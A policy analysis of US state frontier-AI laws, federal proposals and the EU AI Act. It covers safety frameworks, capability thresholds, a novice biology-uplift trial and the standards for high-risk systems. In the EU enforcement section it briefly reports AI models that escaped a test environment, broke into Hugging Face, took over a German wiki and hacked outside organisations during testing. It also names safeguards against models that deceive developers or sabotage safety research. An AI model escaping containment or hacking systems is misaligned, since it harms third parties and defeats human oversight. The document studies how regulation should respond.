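The bill New York's legislators passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred it from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

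The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. Unlike SB 1047, it did not list considerations for judging a developer's care, so a judge would have had even less guidance on what made a risk unreasonable. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

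Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after the December signing, so the ban may technically have been in force for about a week.

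The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* removed the ban rather than making it more specific. It replaced the whole article with one based on California's, and the new text also omits the general duty to implement appropriate safeguards. Legislators could have kept the ban and defined an unreasonable risk as, for example, releasing a model that gives novices working instructions for making a pathogen, without safeguards that outside experts have tested.

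Suppose a developer's tests show that one in 50 attempts to get a model's help with a biological weapon succeeds, and the developer releases the model anyway. Under the 2025 text, the attorney general could have argued that this risk was unreasonable and asked a court to stop the release. Under the 2026 text, the main questions are whether the developer's own framework allowed the release and whether its published summary of the test results was accurate.

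New York's final law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did. A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires only a description of its approach. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will administer the law. The office can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could make some duties more specific without a new statute. But the act has no whistleblower protections.

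The amendments also lowered the casualty threshold from at least 100 people to more than 50, matching California's. New York's amended law therefore defines catastrophe more broadly but does not ban unreasonable risks of causing one.

### What Illinois added

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the act, including its definition of catastrophic risk, follows California's and New York's laws.

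From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the act's transparency and framework requirements. The auditor needs experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

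The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The White House Accord has no such requirement.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check companies against their own standards. If a framework promises that two independent virologists will test every new model, the auditor can ask for their names and reports, but has much less to check if the framework promises only "appropriate expert input".

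Illinois also requires an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns, and its fines match New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The whistleblower rules start in January 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties.

The table compares wording in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act with the closest duties in the three laws. The fines listed are the maximums for large developers.

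| Earlier broad phrase | Specific duty now | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take "reasonable care" to implement "appropriate safeguards" | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Review it yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | California: $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Assess whether a model is "reasonably capable" of critical harm | Publish a transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | By the time of deployment | As above |
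| Report incidents that "demonstrably" increase the risk | Report critical safety incidents, which the laws define more narrowly | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours. All three: 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | As above |
| Provide a "reasonable internal process" for employees' concerns | Offer an anonymous channel (California and Illinois) | Monthly updates to the employee; quarterly reports to directors | California: no set fine, but employees can sue over retaliation |
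| Hire an auditor who follows "best practices" | Hire an independent auditor (Illinois only) | Yearly from 2028; publish the report within 30 days | Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Do not release a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" | None | None | None |

### What developers still decide for themselves

All three laws require a large developer to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it takes when a model reaches them, but none sets a threshold or requires a particular precaution. A company can comply by promising to withhold any model that doubles a novice's success at a laboratory task related to weapons, or by promising that its executives will weigh the risks and benefits before each release.

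The second company is also less likely to be fined. If the first company releases a model that fails its test, the attorney general can compare the result with the promise and sue. The second company would have broken its promise only if its executives never weighed anything. A duty to follow one's own framework makes precise promises legally riskier than vague ones. New York's requirement to describe everything "in detail" and bad publicity may both weaken the incentive to be vague, but neither removes it.

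Developers can also change their frameworks. A company that finds a safeguard too expensive can drop it, publish the new version and explain why. Legislators evidently expected public criticism to discourage this. It probably will for some companies, but others may accept the criticism if they are under pressure from competitors.

Reasonable care hasn't disappeared. Legislators wrote in the opening findings of both SB 53 and New York's amended act that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". This wording creates no duty, but both acts leave duties under other laws in place, so an injured person can still sue for negligence. The developer's published framework may help show that it knew about a danger, and rivals' frameworks may help show what precautions others thought practical. But a negligence suit usually comes after the harm, and a company responsible for thousands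 of deaths might not be able to pay the damages.

### Did the states trade safety for certainty?

AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a particular safety test into a statute, but a weaker one against a duty of reasonable care, because judges would apply that duty to the practices of the time.

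The better argument for disclosure is that the state needs less knowledge to enforce it. An official can see whether a framework is on a company's website and count the days between an incident and its report. A judge applying a duty of reasonable care would have to choose between experts who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The published documents may also make that choice easier. After several years of frameworks, audits and incident reports, legislators should have a better idea of which precautions work.

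CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that matched industry practice became law. These disclosure laws change little for a careful company, but they prevent it from quietly abandoning its framework when a competitor catches up.

What the states gave up matters most when a developer openly follows a bad plan. Suppose a framework lets the chief executive approve any release whose benefits seem to outweigh its risks. Tests show a new model is very helpful for making biological weapons, and the chief executive approves it. The company publishes an accurate summary and files everything on time. It has probably complied with all three laws, and an Illinois auditor might well find no deviation to report. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. Neither California's nor New York's final law expressly gives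 the attorney general that power.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and most frontier developers earn far more. SB 1047's penalties would have been much larger, but the attorney general could have collected them only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. California can now fine a company for missing a deadline even if nobody was in danger.

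The states gave up some protection in exchange for certainty, though they didn't have to. SB 1047 combined deadlines and audits with a ban on unreasonable risk. A legislature could still add such a ban for the clearest cases, but the obstacle has been political. Newsom vetoed that combination, and Hochul signed New York's version only after legislators agreed to change it.

### The federal proposals of 2026

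Congress may yet override much of this state legislation. The Trump administration has sought a single, lighter federal law, and in December 2025 the president ordered officials to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS reports that the administration grew more concerned about frontier models after Anthropic's Mythos proved able, in April 2026, to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. But the executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary system for companies to give the government early access to their models.

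On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. LawAI explains that a discussion draft is a way to get comments before introducing a bill. The act would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

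In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a separate bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Semafor described it as the only AI safety bill with a viable chance of passing before 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. These closely resemble the two provisions that California and New York had dropped. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so companies would have traded several sets of reporting duties for a broader federal duty.

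The senators couldn't agree on how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

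The word "imminent" makes this test much harder to meet than "unreasonable risk" would. Suppose government testers find that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but they know of nobody who is trying to make one. They could argue that releasing the model to millions of people is an unreasonable risk, but it would be harder to convince a judge that a catastrophe is imminent, since the first serious attempt might be months away. By the time the government had evidence of an attempt, the model would already be in use, and if the developer had published its weights, no court could recall them. The strict test also makes it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons or on weak evidence.

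Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) had argued that any federal override should be narrow and that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law. After the leak, the company called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's law take effect on January 1, 2027.

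## Who decides what risk from a powerful model is "acceptable"?

California, New York and Illinois let large developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The EU AI Act imposes a broader duty. Under *Article 55*, a company whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model, "assess and mitigate" the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The article doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. Some risk will always remain, because a model that can help a vaccine researcher can probably also help someone who wants to cause harm.

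The company decides first how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission can overrule it, but had not publicly done so by early December 2026.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts spent nine months drafting a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* describes a way to comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

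A developer preparing to release a model first lists the risks that the model could pose. Every signatory must consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

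The developer must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

The developer sets risk tiers for each of the four risks, with each tier defined by a level of capability that corresponds to a level of risk. For cyberattacks, a lower tier might be finding flaws in small programs, and a higher one might be breaking into a well-defended company's network without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. The developer has to explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough.

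The developer must then test the model with "at least state-of-the-art" methods and try as hard to draw out dangerous capabilities as a real attacker would. If criminals could remove a model's refusals by training it further, the developer can't rely on tests in which the model refuses. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one that met the Code's conditions or the developer searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified.

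The developer then compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin. Suppose its limit for cyberattacks is solving 50 of 100 expert hacking tasks, and the model solves 42. The risk is acceptable with a margin of five tasks but not with a margin of ten. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Otherwise it can go ahead. By the time of release, the developer normally sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

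| Step | What the Code fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Four named risks | "Appropriate" scenarios for how each could happen |
| Set risk tiers | At least one tier that the model has not reached | Where the "appropriate" tiers lie |
| Test the model | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs per relevant test, for the AI Office | "State-of-the-art" methods |
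| Bring in outside evaluators | A public call open for 20 business days, as an example of a proper search | Who is "adequately qualified", and what access is "adequate" |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | No number | The company's own criteria and an "appropriate" safety margin |
| Secure the model | Protection from attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million | "Appropriate" measures against stronger attackers |
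| Report serious incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | What makes a breach or harm "serious" |

The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer can't work out from this whether its safety margin should be five points or ten. But the Code adds that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art, so a company would have trouble defending a test that its rivals had abandoned as too weak.

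The security requirement shows that drafters can make a broad word more concrete without prescribing technology. A company could hire ten professional hackers, give them the budget and time specified in the Code, and see whether they steal the model. The drafters wrote no comparable test for acceptable risk. They could have, for example, limited how much a model may raise an amateur's chance of making a weapon.

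Companies choose how much risk to accept, but they must choose before they know the results, so they can't easily relax their limits to allow a release. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, considers this order an important safeguard. It is limited, though, because a company can update its framework if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. A company that relaxed a limit the month before a release would still leave evidence, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to object.

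### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55 but has to show its compliance in some other way.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can demand information from a company. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model and request access to the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can also order a company to restrict or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide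 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since August 10, sets the procedure for evaluations and fines.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission did not name, and mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation.

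In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over models that had hacked outside organizations during testing that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) still described the matter as questioning. The Commission had announced no fine over the incidents by early December.

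In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies once a company puts a model on the market, but OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to a research model that it never released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the breach.

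A gap in the Act's coverage before release would be a serious weakness, because a model may be most dangerous during testing, before its developer has added all the safeguards. The Code partly fills the gap because signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, but it is less clear what the Commission could do to a company that broke that promise if the Act didn't apply.

OpenAI also filed an incident report about AI agents that had taken over a German wiki. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the takeover. The Code's deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its models badly can report an incident months later and still meet the deadline.

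### How company frameworks define "dangerous"

Companies had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and many of the Code's ideas come from those frameworks. The frameworks describe each threshold as something a model can do and attach precautions to it. The main developers word their thresholds for biological weapons differently from one another.

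| Framework | Threshold for help with biological weapons | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" capability: meaningful help for novices to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use such a weapon | Protection against misuse and theft of the model |
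| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A review before release of whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough |

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by who receives a model's help. Google DeepMind's wording also requires an estimate of the resulting harm. That is closer to what matters but harder to measure, because the harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack, which laboratory tests can't determine.

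Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for a more dangerous model, with narrow exceptions that depended on what other developers did. Version 3, the 2026 revision, dropped that commitment. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company paused, less careful ones could end up in the lead. The new version is firmer about disclosure, with Anthropic promising to publish a risk report every three to six months and to have outsiders review some of them.

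OpenAI's framework already allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. The reasoning makes sense for both companies individually, but if every developer's limit depends on what the others do, the least cautious developer can set the limit for all of them.

### What is "meaningful" help to a novice?

OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, which means help beyond what the novice could have managed without the model. To measure it, researchers must decide who counts as a novice, what other tools the novice would have, which task can safely stand in for making a weapon, and how much improvement is meaningful.

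Hong, Kleinman and colleagues answered the first three questions with a randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. They assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety filters.

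Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus they had to produce was harmless. Nobody gave them a procedure or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance could easily produce.

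Other results slightly favored AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants had trouble getting correct DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

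#### Why the result doesn't settle the threshold

A company might decide that help is "meaningful" if it doubles a novice's chance of success. For the main test, the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. The data are therefore compatible with AI doubling the success rate, leaving it unchanged, or lowering it considerably.

The trial was too small for such a hard task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. For a comparison of two rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

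n ≈ 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement with a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. If AI raised success from 6.6% to 13.2%, a study would need about 250 people per group by this formula, more than three times as many as took part. Eight weeks of supervised laboratory time for 500 people would be expensive, and a company that releases a new model every few months couldn't repeat the study for each one.

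The models have also changed since the trial. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and novices may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

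*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based study, found much larger effects. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Both results can be true, because a person can get the right answer on a screen and still contaminate the cells. But a company may overestimate the danger if it relies only on computer tests, or underestimate it for newer models if it relies on the laboratory trial.

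Developers have partly avoided the problem by taking precautions before they have proof. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treats that model, like its other recent ones, as having High capability in biology and applies the corresponding safeguards. If a company applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, an inconclusive trial is no reason to remove them.

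### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI took the same precautionary approach to cybersecurity when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It treated the model as its first with High cybersecurity capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its framework required for such a model. If the accusation is right, OpenAI also broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

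The missing safeguards were meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes two readings of when OpenAI's framework requires them. The Midas Project held that High capability in cybersecurity was enough. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found no ambiguity in the same documents.

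OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. It assumed that the model was safe in this respect, even though it had assumed that the model was dangerous at hacking when it was similarly unsure. The framework may allow this, but it is hard to see why OpenAI should treat the two cases differently.

The California Attorney General's Office told *Fortune* that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. If the case went to court, a judge would have to decide which side benefits from the ambiguity. In contract disputes, judges often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, here OpenAI. When the state seeks a penalty, however, they may prefer the reading that favors the defendant. The second approach would give companies another reason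 to write vague frameworks. OpenAI could easily have avoided the question by changing its framework, which SB 53 allows as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

A second dispute followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework has a higher threshold, "Critical", at which the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, a model can reach this threshold in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

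Several safety experts thought the models had met this description. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a "plain reading" but pointed out a possible loophole. The framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI didn't tell *Fortune* whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report after a review. The models had also reportedly worked independently for days. This weakens OpenAI's February argument as applied to any later model with similar abilities, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had them.

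### Should regulators set the limit instead?

In older industries, regulators often decide what risk is acceptable. Aviation rules require that catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems be "extremely improbable", which US and European regulators interpret as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Aircraft makers can estimate such small probabilities because they have decades of data on how often each part fails. AI developers have no comparable data for a catastrophe that has never happened. If the AI Office set a limit of one in a billion, companies would probably produce calculations that met it, and nobody could tell whether the calculations were right.

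This supports Schuett and colleagues' case for letting developers design the tests, but it is a much weaker reason to let them decide how much danger is acceptable. An engineer can estimate how much a model helps a novice, but has no special authority to decide how much help the public should tolerate. Most of the people who would die in an epidemic are not the company's customers, and competition gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk.

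A regulator could set a limit on test results instead of on the probability of disaster. For example, it could treat a model as dangerous unless a trial rules out that the model doubles novices' success. The mid-2025 models that Hong and colleagues tested would then count as dangerous, because the confidence interval extends to 2.62. If the regulator instead treated a model as dangerous only when a trial shows that it doubles success, the same models would pass. The burden of proof matters more here than the data, and each company currently decides for itself where that burden lies.

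The AI Office would need enough experts to set such limits well, because a small staff could easily set a limit that is obsolete within months. The Code's drafters recommended that the office's safety unit grow to 100 people, but Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that only 40 employees work on AI safety.

The AI Office could start by comparing companies' limits and safety margins, without setting a number of its own. Signatories have to send it unredacted copies of their frameworks, so it can see figures that the public may never see. If one company requires a margin of ten points and another two, the AI Office can ask the second to explain why its margin is "appropriate", and can open an investigation under Article 55 if the explanation is poor. After a few such decisions, companies would have a much better idea of what "appropriate" requires.

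## What do "appropriate" and "state of the art" require of high-risk AI in the EU?

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems will apply to far more companies than the relatively few that build models powerful enough to pose systemic risk. They cover uses such as ranking job applicants and scoring borrowers, and they require "appropriate" accuracy, "sufficiently representative" data and risks reduced to an "acceptable" level. EU lawmakers expected technical standards to specify what these words mean in practice, but only one of those standards was ready by October 2026. The rules now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

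### How a system becomes high-risk

*Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (Wachter, 2024) explains that software meeting the Act's definition of an AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first applies when the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that product safety law already requires an outside body to check before sale, as with many medical devices.

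A system can also count as high-risk through the Act's Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A listed system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk because it only performs a "narrow procedural task", improves a person's finished work, flags departures from past decisions for a person to review, or does preparatory work.

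Hiring software that only converts résumés to a common format arguably performs a narrow procedural task. But software that ranks applicants by predicted job performance is profiling them, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The company makes this assessment itself and can sell the software without waiting for approval. Wachter calls the exemptions very vague and doubts that authorities will have the time or staff to check many of the assessments.

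### The broad words in the duties

The company that sells the ranking software, which the Act calls the provider, has to interpret at least five open-ended duties.

| Duty | Wording in the Act | What the provider must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" | How many good applicants the software may wrongly reject |
| Data | "Sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors | How many older applicants the data must include |
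| Transparency | "Sufficiently transparent" for customers to interpret the results | Whether a score is enough or customers also need reasons |
| Human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system "effectively" | Whether a recruiter should look at every rejected application |
| Accuracy | An "appropriate level" | What error rate is too high |

A few of the rules are specific. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, and at least two people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

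The other words leave room for large differences. Suppose the provider tests its software on 1,000 past applicants and compares its rankings with an expert panel's. The software is right 90% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time for the 100 applicants over 55. With so few older applicants, the 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. To reduce the margin to 3 points, the provider would need roughly

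n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03² ≈ 683

older applicants. Either number might be "sufficiently representative". The Act also doesn't define bias, explain how to measure it or specify how much is acceptable, as Wachter points out, so the provider can't tell whether the gap between older and younger applicants is a violation.

### How technical standards are meant to help

The Act's authors left such details to harmonised standards, which take four steps to produce and use:

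1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for particular duties.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the texts, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them.
3. The Commission checks each finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A provider that follows the cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it complies with the duties the standard covers.

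Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one must show in some other way that its accuracy is "appropriate". A provider that does follow one is presumed to comply, and an authority that doubts this has to explain what is wrong. The presumption matters more because most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, then put the CE mark on the product to signal that it meets EU law. Products such as medical devices need an outside assessor.

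The committee can't simply copy international standards, because those on AI risk management mostly cover risks to the organization that uses AI, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. When asked about the committee's reliance on international texts, the European Commission (2025) replied that its request has clear provisions on this and that harmonised standards should cover every element of the Act's requirements.

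The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on October 19, 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The Act requires providers to have written quality management procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reporting, and to specify who is responsible for each. These procedures are useful, and an auditor can check whether they exist, but the hiring software company could follow all of them and still not know whether 80% accuracy for older applicants is appropriate.

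### What a risk management standard leaves to the provider

The technical standard on AI risk management is still in development. The best guide to what it might look like is ISO 14971, the international standard for medical-device risk management. According to *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), the draft Act's rules on acceptable risk closely followed the wording of EU medical-device law.

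The table applies the steps of ISO 14971 to software that looks for tumors in medical scans.

| Step | What the manufacturer must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | List ways the software could cause harm, such as missing a tumor | How far to search for unusual cases |
| Estimate risks | Work out how likely and how severe each harm is | The scales and the evidence |
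| Evaluate risks | Compare each risk with criteria it has already written down | The criteria |
| Control risks | Try safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings | Which measures to use |
| Judge the overall remaining risk | Weigh it against the medical benefits | How to weigh them |
| Monitor | Collect information after sale and update the analysis | How much to collect, and how |

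A manufacturer can't skip a step or start with a warning label when it could fix the design. But ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level of risk. One manufacturer might accept missing one tumor in 50 and another only one in 500, and both could follow the standard. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models have much the same freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The AI Act has a similar gap. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they have set in advance and that suit the system's purpose, but they can still choose a low pass mark.

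### How much risk reduction is enough?

The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard. The hiring company could have a second recruiter read each application, then a third.

Medical-device manufacturers had already faced this problem. An earlier version of ISO 14971 let them weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit, though with a strong preference for safety. After the Commission objected in 2010, the European edition stated that manufacturers had to reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

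The organizations that certify devices then said they were unsure where manufacturers could stop. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep considering costs but put the analysis in a separate document. The stricter wording may well have made some devices safer, but it also encouraged manufacturers to hide how they made decisions.

EU device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but it now makes one explicit exception: they need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. For example, a surgical tool that cuts with electricity would burn fewer patients at very low power, but it would no longer work. The Commission's draft of the AI Act copied the phrase without this exception.

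#### Three tests for the same safeguard

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, taken from negligence law. As in Learned Hand's formula, B < P × L, it compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability (P) and size (L) of the harm it would prevent. It also considers how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity, which is why speed limits aren't set at five kilometers an hour.

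They also suggested a stricter version, in which companies must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). British courts have used this idea in workplace safety cases since the 1940s. A company can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit:

B > k × P × L

Here k is greater than 1 and can be higher for more serious risks. Suppose a safeguard costs €300,000 and would prevent an expected €100,000 of harm without making the system less useful.

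| Test | Must the provider add the safeguard? |
|---|---|
| "As far as possible", ignoring cost | Yes |
| Reasonableness, with cost and harm weighted equally | No |
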